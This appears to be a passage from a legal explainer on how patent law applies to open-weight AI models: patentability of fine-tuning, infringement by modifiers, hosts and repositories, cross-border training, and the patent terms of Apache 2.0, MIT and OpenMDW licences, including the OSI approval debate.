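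The Federal Circuit's decision in *Dental Monitoring SAS v. Align Technology, Inc.* (2026) comes closest to ordinary fine-tuning. One claim covered photographing a patient's teeth with a mobile phone and using a neural network, trained on more than 1,000 labelled images, to measure the gap between each tooth and a plastic aligner. The judges held that the network was still generic despite being trained on particular images. Under the patents, users could pick the network from a list of existing ones, including networks from Google and Microsoft, which weakened the owner's case. A modifier who starts from a well-known open-weight model and adds only data would have much the same difficulty.

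Neither ruling is precedential, so later panels of the court need not follow them, and neither involved a new training method like DeepMind's. The *Rensselaer* opinion offers some encouragement for such methods, because it describes generic use of AI as abstract when it lacks something more, "such as" improving the algorithm or making machine learning better. Recentive's lawyer had used those words to describe a trap. The judges now seem to think such an improvement could keep a claim from being abstract, though they have not ruled on it.

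Software claims can still succeed if they are specific enough. In July 2026 the same court revived one of four claims on digital picture frames because that claim set out a specific technical solution (Mealey's, *Judge Wrong To Find 1 Of 4 Digital Frame Patent Claims Abstract*, 2026). The Supreme Court shows little interest in changing the rules. In November it turned down two more eligibility cases on computer-related inventions (Brachmann, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*, 2026).

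Meanwhile, the patent office has become more willing to allow machine-learning claims. In December 2025, its board accepted claims to a modular machine-learning system with defined training data sets in *Ex parte Carmody*. A modifier may therefore obtain a patent that a court later invalidates, and this risk makes the patent worth less in a negotiation.

### Is fine-tuning obvious?

An eligible modification can still be unpatentable because it is obvious. US judges ask whether a skilled engineer would have had a reason to combine what was already known and would have expected the result to work. A known problem in the field can be that reason.

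Suppose a modifier fine-tunes an open-weight model on 50,000 commercial leases and it becomes better at drafting leases. A patent claim to fine-tuning on leases would very likely be obvious, even if nobody had done it before, because engineers expect a model to improve at the kind of text it trains on and developers release weights partly so that people will fine-tune them. The modifier would have a better case if the work depended on something surprising, such as a way of labelling clauses that specialists expected to fail. The modifier should then claim the labelling method rather than the use of leases.

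Appeals courts have rarely ruled on this. ip fray's *Dental AI patent still has teeth after Federal Circuit vacates decision* reports that the patent office's board found all 15 claims of one of the Dental Monitoring patents obvious. The Federal Circuit set that finding aside in August 2026. According to Schwegman's *Pulling Teeth for Priority*, the dispute was about the date from which an earlier patent filing counts against a later one, not about whether training on dental images is inventive.

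A new fine-tuning method, such as low-rank adaptation, has a better chance of being patented. Hu, Shen and colleagues reported in *LoRA* that, compared with full fine-tuning, the method cut the number of trained values for the language model GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. It matched or exceeded the quality of full fine-tuning on several models and, unlike earlier adapters, did not slow the model down in use. A patent lawyer would cite these results as evidence that the method was more than a routine step.

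An examiner could point to Microsoft's own earlier work. *Low-footprint adaptation and personalization for a deep neural network* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2016) is a patent, filed in 2014, on adapting speech-recognition networks. In a conference paper from the same period, the engineers described retraining a full table of weights for each speaker, then storing only a low-rank version of the difference from the original. The stored result has the same form as low-rank adaptation, W + BA. They compressed the change after training, which saves storage, whereas Hu and colleagues trained the small tables B and A from the start, which also saves memory during training. Whether that step was obvious could be decided either way, but there is hardly any case for calling ordinary fine-tuning on leases non-obvious.

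### The transformer and low-rank adaptation patents

Nearly all large language models use the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Google's first US patent on it, number 10,452,978, was issued in 2019, and its term runs to 2038. The main claim covers a system with an encoder, which turns the input into internal representations, and a decoder, which produces the output from them. The encoder must contain self-attention layers, in which each position in the text draws on the others.

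Google's researchers designed that system for translation. Most of today's open-weight chat models have only a decoder, so they lack an element of the claim and its wording does not cover them. Their developers still cannot ignore Google, which obtained a separate patent on decoder-only networks in 2023. Several patents with different claims can cover what people think of as one invention, so anyone who wants to know whether a model falls under them must check each one.

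Microsoft applied for a US patent on low-rank adaptation in 2021. It cannot use the application to block anyone until the patent office grants it, and applicants often narrow their claims before then. A granted claim to the method would be an improvement patent. Hu and colleagues add their tables to the layers of a transformer, so anyone who uses the method on a model covered by Google's claims could need permission from both companies. A modifier can avoid low-rank adaptation by training all the weights, at greater cost, but still has to keep the transformer's architecture.

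### Europe and China

The European Patent Office treats AI models as mathematics, which is not patentable in itself. A model can contribute to a patentable invention if it serves a specific technical purpose, such as detecting irregular heartbeats, or if its design is adapted to a particular computer's internal workings. Sorting documents by their content does not count as a technical purpose. When deciding whether an invention is obvious, the office considers only features that help solve a technical problem. A model fine-tuned to read heart signals might therefore qualify in Europe, but one fine-tuned to draft leases would be hard to patent.

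Europe can also be stricter than the United States about improvements to models themselves. In decision T 702/20 (2022), an appeal board considered a neural network from Mitsubishi with fewer connections than usual, which the applicant said needed less storage. The board found that this did not show the smaller network did the same job better, because it would not learn the same thing as the full one. The American panel in *Desjardins*, by contrast, counted reduced storage in DeepMind's favour. DeepMind could partly answer the European objection, since its method is meant to preserve what the model could already do.

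China's patent office accepts improvements to AI algorithms that make a computer work better internally, for instance by using less storage or running faster. The version of its examination guidelines in force since January 2026 includes two examples that fit the contrast above. In the first, an applicant counts ships in images with a method already known for counting fruit on trees, changing little except the training images, which the guidelines treat as obvious. In the second, an applicant reworks a network's layers so that it can grade scrap steel, which the guidelines treat as inventive.

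### How a release affects later patents

"Prior art" is everything that was public before a patent application was filed. It can defeat a patent anywhere in the world, whoever published it. A paper about a new fine-tuning method stops others from patenting the method or obvious variations on it. Companies sometimes publish inventions for this reason alone.

A modifier who posts a derivative model with a full description of the method used to make it has one year to file for a US patent, but waiting is risky. This grace period mainly protects against repeats of the inventor's own disclosure, so if another team publishes a variation before the modifier files, the patent office may count it against the modifier. China and Europe have no such grace period, apart from narrow exceptions such as a leak.

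Google avoided the problem by filing its first transformer application in May 2017, about three weeks before its researchers posted their paper. Publishing a method does not protect a modifier against another company that applied for a patent on it earlier. The earlier application can stay secret for 18 months, so the modifier can publish in good faith and only later discover it.

Published code and settings reveal a model's architecture, but the weights seldom reveal how the developer trained them. If the developer keeps the training method secret, another company may invent it independently and patent it. The developer can also lose its own right to patent the method. In *Celanese v. International Trade Commission* (2024), the Federal Circuit held that a company could not patent a secret process because it had sold goods made with the process more than a year before applying. Selling access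 to a model trained by a secret method might have the same effect.

An inventor's own old publications also count as prior art. Microsoft's speech-recognition work had been public for years when the company applied for a patent on low-rank adaptation, so the one-year US grace period did not cover it. The paper by Hu and colleagues is now prior art against anyone, including Microsoft, who tries to patent a small variation on the method.

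## Which acts of copying, training and hosting infringe a patent

Even a valid patent on part of a model does not cover everything people do with the model. Under section 271(a) of the US patent statute (*Infringement of patent*), a person infringes directly by making, using, selling or offering to sell the invention in the United States, or by importing it. Copying is not listed, so whether someone who downloads, trains or hosts a model infringes depends on what the patent claims.

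### Direct infringement

Direct infringement requires neither knowledge nor intent, so a bank that runs a model with a patented router infringes even if nobody there has heard of the patent. The law firm Volpe Koenig warns that a company can comply with an open-source copyright licence and still face a patent claim over the same software. Non-profit users have little protection in the United States. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), the Federal Circuit limited the exception for experiments to idle curiosity and similar purposes, so it does not cover a university's ordinary research. European countries generally exempt private, non-commercial acts and experiments on the invention itself.

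If the claim covers a system, the infringer must have the whole system. *Microsoft v. AT&T* (2007) concerned a patent on a computer that encoded recorded speech. Windows contained the necessary code, but the Supreme Court explained, in an opinion reproduced by FindLaw, that neither a boxed copy of Windows nor a bare computer infringed, and that infringement began only when someone installed Windows on the computer. By the same reasoning, a weights file on a disk becomes part of a "text-generating system" only when someone loads it into a computer with the code that runs it. Klarquist's *Patent Defenses* describes a similar 2021 ruling that a company supplying video-game software did not directly infringe a hardware claim, because its customers installed the software.

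Patent lawyers try to close this gap by also claiming a storage medium, such as a disk or a memory chip, that holds the program. Anyone who copies the program may then infringe before running it. These claims are a poor fit for weights because they usually require instructions for a computer to carry out. Those instructions are in the model's code, which people often download separately as part of a general software library.

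A method claim covers the performance of its steps, and one person normally has to perform all of them. Selling software that can carry out the method does not count as performing it. Filewrapper's *Integrating infringing component into larger product does not escape contributory infringement* (2009) describes the Federal Circuit's reasoning in *Ricoh v. Quanta* that software only contains instructions, and that nobody performs the method until the software runs on suitable hardware.

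### One derivative from release to use

Suppose that a developer owns two patent claims. One is the system claim used earlier, to sub-networks, a router and a counter. The other is to a pretraining method, that is, a way of first training a model on a large body of general text:

> A method of training a text-generating network, comprising (a) starting from random weights; (b) ranking the training documents by difficulty; and (c) training the network on them from easiest to hardest.

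The developer uses both inventions in a base model and publishes the weights. A modifier fine-tunes the model on commercial leases and posts the derivative in a public repository. The modifier owns a claim to the fine-tuning method:

> A method of adapting a trained network, comprising (a) feeding new documents through the network to find which sub-networks it uses most on them; and (b) training only those sub-networks.

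A hosting company runs the derivative for paying customers, a law firm runs it on its own computers, and a second modifier uses the same fine-tuning method to adapt it to insurance policies. A rival developer pretrains its own model on documents ordered from easy to hard, but without a router. These acts all take place in the United States, and nobody has a patent licence. In practice, many open-weight licences grant some patent permission, which can change the result.

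| Party | Developer's architecture claim | Developer's pretraining claim | Modifier's fine-tuning claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| First modifier | Infringes by running the model during training and testing | Does not infringe | Owns the claim |
| Repository | Does not directly infringe by storing and sending files | Does not infringe | Does not infringe |
| Hosting company | Infringes by running the model | Does not infringe | Does not infringe |
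| Law firm | Infringes by running the model | Does not infringe | Does not infringe |
| Second modifier | Infringes by running the model | Does not infringe | Infringes by repeating the method |
| Rival developer | Does not infringe | Infringes by training | Does not infringe |

The architecture claim covers anyone who runs a model that still has the three parts, no matter how many times the original has been fine-tuned. It also covers someone who modifies the model and publishes only an adapter, because they ran the base model to train the adapter.

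The pretraining claim does not cover anyone who builds on the developer's weights. Modifiers start from trained weights instead of random ones and never rank documents by difficulty, and running the finished model does not repeat any step of the method. TT Consultants' *AI and Machine Learning FTO*, a guide from a patent-search firm, likewise identifies the party that did the training as the potential direct infringer. If the claim omitted step (a), it would also cover a modifier who continued training the base model on new documents sorted from easiest to hardest.

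The first modifier has the same difficulty. The fine-tuning claim is useful against the second modifier, and against the developer if it adopts the method for its next release, but the hosting company can sell access to the derivative without infringing the claim. To control the derivative, a modifier needs a claim to something that remains in the finished model, such as the forecasting counter.

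The hosting company's customers may also infringe the architecture claim. The Federal Circuit held in *Centillion v. Qwest* (2011) that people "use" a system if they put the whole system to work and benefit from it, even when another company owns part of the equipment. A customer who sends a question to a hosted model arguably does this. The developer would still probably sue the hosting company, because it is a single defendant with more money than most of its thousands of customers.

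### Helping others to infringe

The repository in this example never runs the model, but it may supply thousands of people who do. Under US law, such a supplier can be liable for induced infringement or contributory infringement, both of which require that someone else directly infringes.

Inducement under section 271(b) means actively encouraging someone else to infringe. The supplier must know of the patent and know that the acts it encourages infringe. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court accepted wilful blindness in place of knowledge. A supplier is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that it is causing infringement and deliberately avoids finding out. In *Commil v. Cisco* (2015), the court held that believing a patent to be invalid is no defence.

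Contributory infringement, under section 271(c), covers anyone who sells, offers to sell or imports a component that is a material part of the invention. The supplier must know that the component is specially made for infringing use, and the component must have no substantial non-infringing use. An ordinary graphics chip does not qualify, because it has many other uses. Klarquist notes that here too, under *Commil*, the supplier must know of both the patent and the infringement.

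The Supreme Court narrowed liability for inducing infringement in June 2026, in *Hikma v. Amarin*. Amarin's heart drug had two approved uses, one of which was still patented. Hikma sold a generic version with a label that left out the patented use, but doctors could prescribe it for either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Patent Infringement Liability for “Skinny Label” Generic Drugs* (2026), Amarin relied on press releases that called the product "generic Vascepa" and quoted combined sales figures for both uses. The Federal Circuit had let the suit proceed because a doctor could read the label and press releases as encouragement to prescribe the generic for the patented use.

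The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It asked what Hikma had done to encourage infringement, not merely how doctors might understand it. According to the Fed Circuit Blog (2026), statements must be designed to encourage infringement, and knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. Nixon Peabody's *Supreme Court tightens active steps requirement for skinny label inducement claims* (2026) quotes the court as excluding "ordinary acts incident to product distribution". The court also rejected Hikma's proposed rule that only an express instruction to infringe would count. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Protects ‘Skinny Label’ Generic Drug Pathway* reports that implicit encouragement can be enough if it is clear and affirmative.

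In a 2021 piece on Patently-O, open-source hardware advocates argued that the earlier, looser test could make people who publish designs for free liable for patented uses they had never mentioned. *Hikma* removes much of that risk, and the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make inducement harder to plead outside the drug industry as well.

### Publishing weights or a fine-tuning script

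*Hikma* may be of limited help to a modifier who publishes weights. The generic drug in that case had a use that no valid patent covered, but a model with the patented router has almost no such use, because every answer it produces passes through the router. A modifier who posts the derivative with instructions for running it is therefore telling people to do something that infringes the architecture claim.

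The better defence is lack of knowledge, since few people who upload a model have read the developer's patents. A letter that identifies the patent and explains how the model infringes it would weaken this defence, and anyone who kept the instructions online afterwards would run a real risk of liability. A repository with millions of files is in a stronger position than the modifier, because it can argue that storing files and sending them on request is ordinary distribution, and that it never encouraged anyone to run this particular model.

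A fine-tuning script is easier to separate from infringement, because users can adapt a model in other ways. If a free software library offers ten fine-tuning methods, one of them patented, and describes each neutrally, the patent owner would struggle after *Hikma* to show active encouragement. A tutorial that recommends the patented method and supplies the command to run it comes much closer to active encouragement, if its author knows of the patent. No US court appears to have decided either case.

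Contributory infringement seems hard to apply to anything published free of charge, because section 271(c) requires a sale, an offer to sell or an import. A company that sells a fine-tuning package is at greater risk. In *Ricoh*, the Federal Circuit held that a seller cannot avoid liability by building an infringing component into a larger product that has lawful uses. By that logic, if a paid library includes a separate module that only performs a patented method, the library's other, noninfringing methods would not excuse the seller.

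European law is stricter on free releases. The Agreement on a Unified Patent Court prohibits supplying, or offering to supply, the means for an essential element of an invention, and it does not mention payment. The prohibition applies if the supplier knew or should have known that the means were suitable and intended for putting the invention to use. *AI and IPR Infringement*, by the legal scholars Vesala and Ballardini, says there is no doubt that offering a trained neural network can infringe a patent indirectly if the network facilitates infringement.

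The closest American lawsuit ended without a ruling. FriendliAI, a South Korean company, had patented a way for a server to handle many requests to a language model at once. Older systems processed requests in fixed batches, so a short answer had to wait for the longest one in its batch to finish. FriendliAI's method adds new requests to a running batch as memory becomes available. Akin's *Generative AI Companies Face Off in Patent Infringement Suit* (2023) reports that FriendliAI sued Hugging Face in Delaware in July 2023 over a program called Text Generation Inference.

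FriendliAI sued Hugging Face both for running the program in its own services and for letting others download it. According to Ex Parte's *Friendliai Inc v. Hugging Face Inc*, FriendliAI relied on a storage-medium claim and alleged that the program's documentation induced customers to infringe. It had sent a warning letter a week before suing, which helped it allege knowledge. Hugging Face challenged the patent at the patent office, and Docket Alarm's *Hugging Face, Inc. v. FriendliAI Inc* records that a settlement ended that challenge in January 2025. The terms are confidential, according to Mealey's *Parties Resolve AI Dynamic Batching Patent Fight*. The patent covered a general way of running models, so a host could face the same claim whichever open-weight model it offered.

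### Methods split between several parties

Different organisations often carry out different stages of building a model, which creates a problem for method claims. The leading case is *Akamai v. Limelight* (2015). Akamai had a patent on delivering web content through a network of servers. Limelight performed most of the steps for its customers, but the customers tagged the content they wanted delivered. In 2014 the Supreme Court had ruled that Limelight could not be liable for inducement unless somebody had directly infringed.

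The full Federal Circuit then widened direct infringement. All the steps must still be "performed by or attributable to a single entity", as quoted in Wiley's *Federal Circuit Patent Bulletin*. But a company is now responsible for a step that someone else performs if it makes that step a condition of receiving a benefit and establishes how or when the person performs it. Banner Witcoff's *Akamai v. Limelight* notes that this goes beyond agents and contractors. According to Midpage's *Akamai Technologies, Inc. v. Limelight Networks, Inc*, Limelight met the test because customers had to tag their content to use the service and Limelight showed them how through contracts, welcome letters and technical support. The court reinstated the jury's verdict against Limelight.

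DeepMind's claimed retraining method estimates each weight's importance before training on a new task. Suppose a developer published these importance estimates along with its model's weights, and another company owned a patent on the method. The developer would have performed the first step, and each person who fine-tuned the model would perform the rest. The developer doesn't require anyone to fine-tune the model, and the people who do have no control over the developer, so probably nobody directly infringes. Without direct infringement, nobody can be liable for inducing it.

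A paid fine-tuning service looks more like Limelight. If the service requires customers to label their examples in a format it prescribes before it starts training, a court could treat the labelling as the service's own act. The service would then be liable for infringing a patented method that includes both labelling and training.

Members of a joint enterprise are also responsible for one another's steps. A joint enterprise requires an agreement, a common purpose, a shared financial interest and an equal right of control. Volunteers who improve one another's models over the internet would rarely meet all four conditions, though a formal consortium of companies might.

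A careful patent lawyer can avoid most of these problems by writing the claim so that one party performs every step. For example, a step worded as "obtaining an estimate of each weight's importance" covers a modifier who downloads the estimates, but one worded as "calculating" the estimate may not.

### Training and hosting across borders

A US patent covers acts in the United States. If the rival developer pretrains its model on rented computers in Norway, it does not infringe the American pretraining claim, even if its engineers work in California. TT Consultants therefore advises companies to ask where the training computers were located.

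Congress closed a similar gap for manufactured goods with section 271(g), which prohibits importing, selling or using a product made by a process patented in the United States. The section covers a chemical made abroad by such a process, but it would cover the rival's model only if weights are a "product".

Existing cases suggest that model weights are not a product made by a patented process under Section 271(g). In *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), the Federal Circuit held that the product must be a physical article, which excludes information. It applied the same rule to emails in *NTP v. Research In Motion* (2005) (Klarquist, *Sec. 271(g) Infringement*). A patent owner could reply that the information in *Bayer* was research data for people to read, whereas weights make a machine work. The owner could also argue that a drive holding the weights is a physical article. But training produces the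 weights, not the drive, so the owner would probably lose unless a higher court changed the rule.

If weights did count as a product under section 271(g), the patent owner would not have to show that a single party performed the whole process, because the Federal Circuit held in *Syngenta v. Willowood* (2019) that the section does not require this. But the section excludes a product that later processes have "materially changed", so a heavily fine-tuned derivative might fall outside it. An importer who neither controlled the training nor knew about the patented process may also owe nothing for the period before it received notice.

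German law is more favorable to the patent owner. In 2012 the Federal Court of Justice treated video data encoded by a patented method as a product of that method. In 2016 it refused to do the same for the results of a genetic test, which merely conveyed information. Weights are arguably more like the encoded video than the test results, since a computer operates on them directly.

Patent owners in the United States can also ask the International Trade Commission, a federal agency, to block infringing imports. In *ClearCorrect* (2015), a case about digital models of teeth sent from Pakistan, the Federal Circuit ruled that the commission has power only over material things. *AI and Section 337 Investigations* (Fues and Garg, 2026) concludes that AI software delivered electronically may be beyond the commission's reach, but that devices containing it are not. The commission could therefore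 block a shipment of robots with an infringing model inside, but probably not a download of the same model.

Section 271(f) prohibits supplying components from the United States for others to combine abroad in a way that would infringe if done domestically. The main dispute in *Microsoft v. AT&T* was whether Microsoft had done this by sending master copies of Windows to foreign manufacturers, who made further copies and installed those. The Supreme Court held that only a physical copy of software can be a component, and that Microsoft had not supplied the copies made abroad. It compared software in the abstract to a blueprint, which contains instructions for building a device but is not part of it. The court said AT&T's remedy was to obtain and enforce foreign patents.

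An American modifier could rely on this ruling when people in other countries download its weights, because each download creates a new copy abroad. The facts differ somewhat, since Microsoft's customers never installed the master copy itself, whereas someone who downloads a model usually runs the downloaded file itself. The Federal Circuit has since held that section 271(f) does not apply to method claims, so the owner of a patent on a training method could not use that section.

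Moving a hosting service abroad gives less protection than moving the training. In *NTP*, BlackBerry emails passed through a relay in Canada. The Federal Circuit held that American customers still used the patented system in the United States, because they controlled it and benefited from it there, but the method claims failed because one step took place in Canada. A company that serves American customers from Canadian computers could therefore face a suit over the architecture claim.

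### Finding out how a model was trained

A patent owner has to discover infringement before it can act on it. This is easy for the architecture claim, because the published code and settings show whether a derivative still has the three parts. A company that runs a model privately reveals less, but it may have advertised which open-weight model it uses.

A pretraining method is much harder to detect from the weights. After the *Desjardins* decision, a lawyer at Barnes & Thornburg welcomed the prospect of patents on training methods but asked how owners would detect infringement "behind closed doors". If competitors can use a method without being caught, they have little reason to pay for it, so keeping the method secret becomes more attractive than patenting it.

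Fine-tuning an open-weight model can leave more evidence, because the weights before and after are both public. Suppose a modifier uses low-rank adaptation with an inner size of 8 and adds the correction to the base model's weights. An investigator can subtract the old 4,096-by-4,096 table from the new one. Apart from rounding, every column of the difference will be a combination of the same eight columns, which would be very unlikely after ordinary fine-tuning. For the lease modifier's method, the same subtraction would show that only some sub-networks had changed. It would not prove how the person who trained them chose them, a step the claim also requires.

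Developers sometimes publish the evidence a patent holder would otherwise lack. Technical reports released with open-weight models often describe the training in detail, and a report that matched each step of a patent claim would be close to an admission. FriendliAI's complaint relied on similar material, Hugging Face's own documentation, which advertised continuous batching as a feature. Developers who worry about patents can publish less, but this makes it harder for others to learn how a model was made.

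In a US lawsuit, the patent owner can also demand the defendant's training code, logs and internal messages, and can question its engineers under oath. This process, called discovery, makes secret infringement risky for a large company with many employees and records. But the owner needs a reasonable basis for the accusation before filing suit, so discovery mainly helps confirm an existing suspicion. Courts in continental Europe generally order much less disclosure.

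Another rule helps owners whose claim depends on a product made by a patented process. If it is substantially likely that the defendant used the process, and the owner has made a reasonable effort to find out but failed, a US court will presume that the defendant used it unless the defendant proves otherwise. This would be useful against a secretive developer, but it applies only if weights count as a product.

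The same uncertainty limits what a patent owner gains by proving infringement. If a court orders the developer to stop using the weights, the developer would have to retrain the model without the patented method, which TT Consultants warns can be very expensive. But if weights are not a product, the infringement ended when the training did. The developer would owe damages for the training run and could not repeat it, but it could probably keep running the model, and so could everyone who had downloaded it.

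## What patent permission open-weight licences give

The licence published with an open-weight model usually lets people who download the model use at least some of the developer's patents. Some developers use general software licences, chiefly Apache 2.0 and MIT. Others write their own, as Meta did for Llama. A third option is OpenMDW, a licence for AI models that the Linux Foundation drafted with Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and others. The licence affects which patents the developer can still enforce against people who modify the model, and what those people lose if they sue.

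### Which patents Apache 2.0 covers

The Apache Software Foundation published the Apache 2.0 licence in 2004. Under section 3, every "contributor" gives every user patent permission to make, use, sell and import the work, worldwide and free of charge. Contributors cannot withdraw this permission unless the user brings a patent suit over the work.

The contributors are the party that releases the work and anyone else whose submissions that party has included. A large software project can have thousands, but an open-weight model usually has one because developers rarely accept outside changes to the weights.

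Each contributor licenses only the patent claims that are "necessarily infringed" by its contribution, alone or combined with the work it was added to. The developer's claim to a system with sub-networks, a router and a counter meets this test, since nobody can run the model without those parts. The claim to a pretraining method probably does not, though it might if the release included a training script that ranks documents by difficulty.

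Patents on fine-tuning methods are also likely to fall outside the licence, because people can use the model without fine-tuning it. If Microsoft obtains its patent on low-rank adaptation, it could release a model under Apache 2.0 and still demand royalties from anyone who adapts the model that way. Someone who fine-tunes the model could object that the licence expressly allows derivative works, so Microsoft cannot charge people for making them. That argument is good if the patent covers every practical way of fine-tuning, but weak if they could have trained all the weights instead.

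Under the Apache Software Foundation's guidance, the test applies to the work as it stood when the contributor added to it. Other people's later additions do not bring more of the contributor's patents under the licence. But if the contributor later acquires a patent that covers its original contribution, users get a licence to that patent too.

Apache 2.0 may not cover model weights, because it defines the licensed work as a "work of authorship" and weights may have no legal author. The Linux Foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025), which promotes the foundation's own alternative, argues that releasing a model under Apache 2.0 can leave it unclear whether the weights are licensed at all and how patents affect reuse. The practical risk seems small, because a developer that labelled its weights "Apache 2.0" would have trouble persuading a judge that the label covered only the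 accompanying code.

### Whether the permission covers a heavily modified model

The copyright licence in section 2 of Apache 2.0 expressly covers derivative works, but the patent licence in section 3 mentions only "the Work". A developer could therefore argue that the patent licence covers its original model but not a fine-tuned one.

This argument would probably fail for ordinary fine-tuning. The licence allows people to modify the work, and the patent permission would be nearly useless if it lapsed with the first change. US courts also stop patent owners from effectively taking back rights they have licensed. In *TransCore v. Electronic Transaction Consultants* (2009), a patent owner had settled a dispute by promising not to sue over certain patents. It then sued one of the other side's customers over a related patent it had obtained after the settlement. The Federal Circuit found an implied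 licence to the later patent, because the promise would otherwise have been worth little.

The permission is less secure when a modification falls under a patent that the base model did not infringe. This matters more than how much of the model the modifier has changed. Suppose a modifier adds an image module, and the developer has a separate patent on connecting such modules to a router. The original release had no image module, so it did not infringe that patent, and the developer's licence did not cover the patent.

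The patent licence also depends on using the released work. A company that reads the developer's technical paper, writes its own router and trains new weights gets no licence, even though its model has the same architecture. Someone who distils the model into a different one also gets no licence. Google's patent on decoder-only networks may be an example. If it covers Gemma 4, which Google released under Apache 2.0, the licence gives permission to people who use or adapt Gemma 4, but not to people who use another company's model.

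### MIT and the argument for an implied licence

The MIT licence doesn't mention patents. It allows anyone to "deal in the Software without restriction", including by using, copying, modifying and selling it, as long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text.

One way to find patent permission in those words is to read them as an express patent licence. "Use" and "sell" are acts that a patent owner can forbid, whereas US copyright law gives no general right to control the use of a program. Also, someone who can be sued for using the software does not have permission to deal in it without restriction.

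The other is to argue that the developer's conduct implied a licence. In the leading case, *De Forest Radio Telephone Co. v. United States* (1927), AT&T held rights under De Forest's patents on the triode, a vacuum tube. During the First World War, it told the US government that it would not interfere with the manufacture of the tubes for the army, and it gave the manufacturers drawings and information. The Supreme Court held that this amounted to a licence, because no particular form of words is necessary if the owner's language or conduct shows consent. A developer that posts weights with instructions for running them has shown consent at least as clearly.

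Either argument should protect a modifier who runs or fine-tunes the model, but the limits of that protection are harder to predict than under Apache 2.0. The MIT text does not specify which patents it covers or mention affiliates or patents acquired later. No US appeals court appears to have ruled on these points. The MIT licence also has no defensive termination clause, so a modifier can sue the developer for patent infringement and keep using the model.

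### OpenMDW and defensive termination

OpenMDW is almost as short as the MIT licence but names the rights it covers. Users may deal in the released materials without restriction, under all "copyright, patent, database, and trade secret rights included or embodied therein". The materials can include the weights, architecture, code, data and documentation. *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* (White, 2025) notes that the licence does not limit the field of use or require derivatives to be released on the same terms. People who redistribute the materials must keep the licence text and notices. The licence does not restrict the model's outputs.

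This wording may cover more patents than Apache 2.0 does, but it doesn't specify whether trained weights "embody" the patented method that produced them. A user could argue that they do, even though running the weights does not repeat the method. The developer could answer that a method exists only when someone performs it.

OpenMDW also has a wider defensive termination clause, under which a user who sues over the model loses the licence. Older licences differ in which suits trigger termination and what the user loses. IBM's early open-source licences could end because of patent suits unrelated to the licensed software, and people in the open-source community criticised this. Facebook met similar criticism in about 2016 for a clause that, as Fontana puts it, "seemed to unwittingly revive" this approach. Later licences mostly confined the clause to suits claiming that the licensed work itself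 infringes. A user who brings such a suit loses only the patent licence under Apache 2.0, but also loses the copyright permission under the Mozilla Public License 2.0.

Under OpenMDW-1.1, released in May 2026, a user who sues anyone for patent or copyright infringement over the released materials loses all rights under the licence, unless they are responding to a corresponding suit against them. Apache 2.0 has no such exception, so someone who modifies a model and answers the developer's suit with a patent counterclaim over that model loses the patent licence.

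### The debate at the Open Source Initiative

In August 2026 the Linux Foundation asked the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that decides which licences it recognises as open source, to approve OpenMDW-1.1. In *For Approval*, the message that opened the debate on a public mailing list, Dolan (2026) said the only substantive change from version 1.0 was that copyright suits now ended the licence too. Company lawyers had asked for this change.

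In *For Approval*, Fontana (2026), a lawyer at Red Hat and a former OSI board member, objected to the change and could think of no approved licence that clearly ended because of a copyright suit. Under the clause, someone who sues because the weights contain their work could lose the right to use both the model and Python code supplied with the weights. Many open-source programmers already believe that developers trained models on their code unlawfully, and these programmers would have to give up the model and its tools to sue.

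Dolan replied that patents were the realistic threat to software when Apache 2.0 appeared, but copyright is the realistic threat to models because developers build them from large collections of existing works. Dolan argued that in either case, users should not rely on a licence while telling a court that the licensed material is unlawful. They can still sue and seek every remedy, but they must stop using the model under that licence. A suit over a particular output does not end the licence unless the plaintiff also claims that the model itself infringes. Dolan later cited the library organisation OCLC's earlier OSI-approved licence, which ends if the user sues a contributor for any intellectual property infringement.

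Pamela Chestek, an open-source lawyer, told Dolan that patents and copyrights should be treated differently. A company can infringe a patent it has never heard of, but copyright infringement requires copying, so a victim might have to give up a licence in order to challenge a deliberate wrong. Dolan doubted that a wronged programmer would want to keep using the offending model when many others were available. The termination clause was aimed at companies like SCO, which claimed that Linux infringed its rights while still distributing Linux itself. Chestek opposed version 1.1 but was open to approving version 1.0 if the Linux Foundation clarified a passage that makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights.

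Moming Duan, a researcher on AI licensing, pointed out that people cannot tell from a model's weights whether it contains their work, and may find out only after they have accepted the licence and begun using the model. Maffulli (2026) answered in *For Approval* that such a person can test the model, find the infringement and sue, and would then lose only the right to keep using the model.

Giving up the model matters little to someone who only tried it, but it can seriously harm a business that depends on it. A newspaper that built its archive search on an OpenMDW model would have to replace the model before suing over copies of its articles in the weights. Dolan's answer to Chestek is weakest here, since the newspaper may have chosen the model in good faith and switching could cost more than the claim is worth. Patent owners face the same choice, but they can often check the published architecture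 before they adopt a model.

Others wanted clearer limits on what a user could lose. In *For Approval*, Sado (2026) suggested confining the clause to a specific release or to materials the licensor lists. Dolan said the text already did this, because each release is a separate agreement and a suit over one does not affect the others. Dolan saw no need to change the licence, but offered guidance encouraging developers to list the contents of each release.

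Dolan also argued that the OSI's Open Source Definition contains no rule about termination, so the objections amounted to proposals to amend it. Fontana replied that earlier approvals do not bind the OSI, and that it may reject a licence for failing to provide "software freedom" even if nobody can identify a specific rule it breaks.

The debate was still going on at the end of August. The headlines on the OSI's blog in late November, including *Open Source AI Salons and What’s Next* (2026), did not announce a decision. Developers are already using OpenMDW. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), the project's own count, found 48 models or groups of models from 12 publishers under one of the two versions. A rejection would not cancel the licences on models already released.

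### The terms of particular releases

The table below covers the patent terms only. Some of these releases also have use restrictions, which raise separate questions.

| Release | Licence | Patent permission | Suits that end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Meta's own | Covers Meta's "intellectual property" in the release, without naming patents | Any infringement claim over the model or its outputs; the user loses the whole licence |
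| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Apache 2.0 | Express, for claims the release necessarily infringes | Patent suits over the model; the user loses the patent licence only |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | MIT, with a branding rule for very large businesses | Not mentioned; depends on the arguments above | None |
| Qwen3.5 (February 2026) | Apache 2.0 | Same as gpt-oss | Same as gpt-oss |
| Gemma 4 (April 2026) | Apache 2.0 | Same as gpt-oss | Same as gpt-oss |
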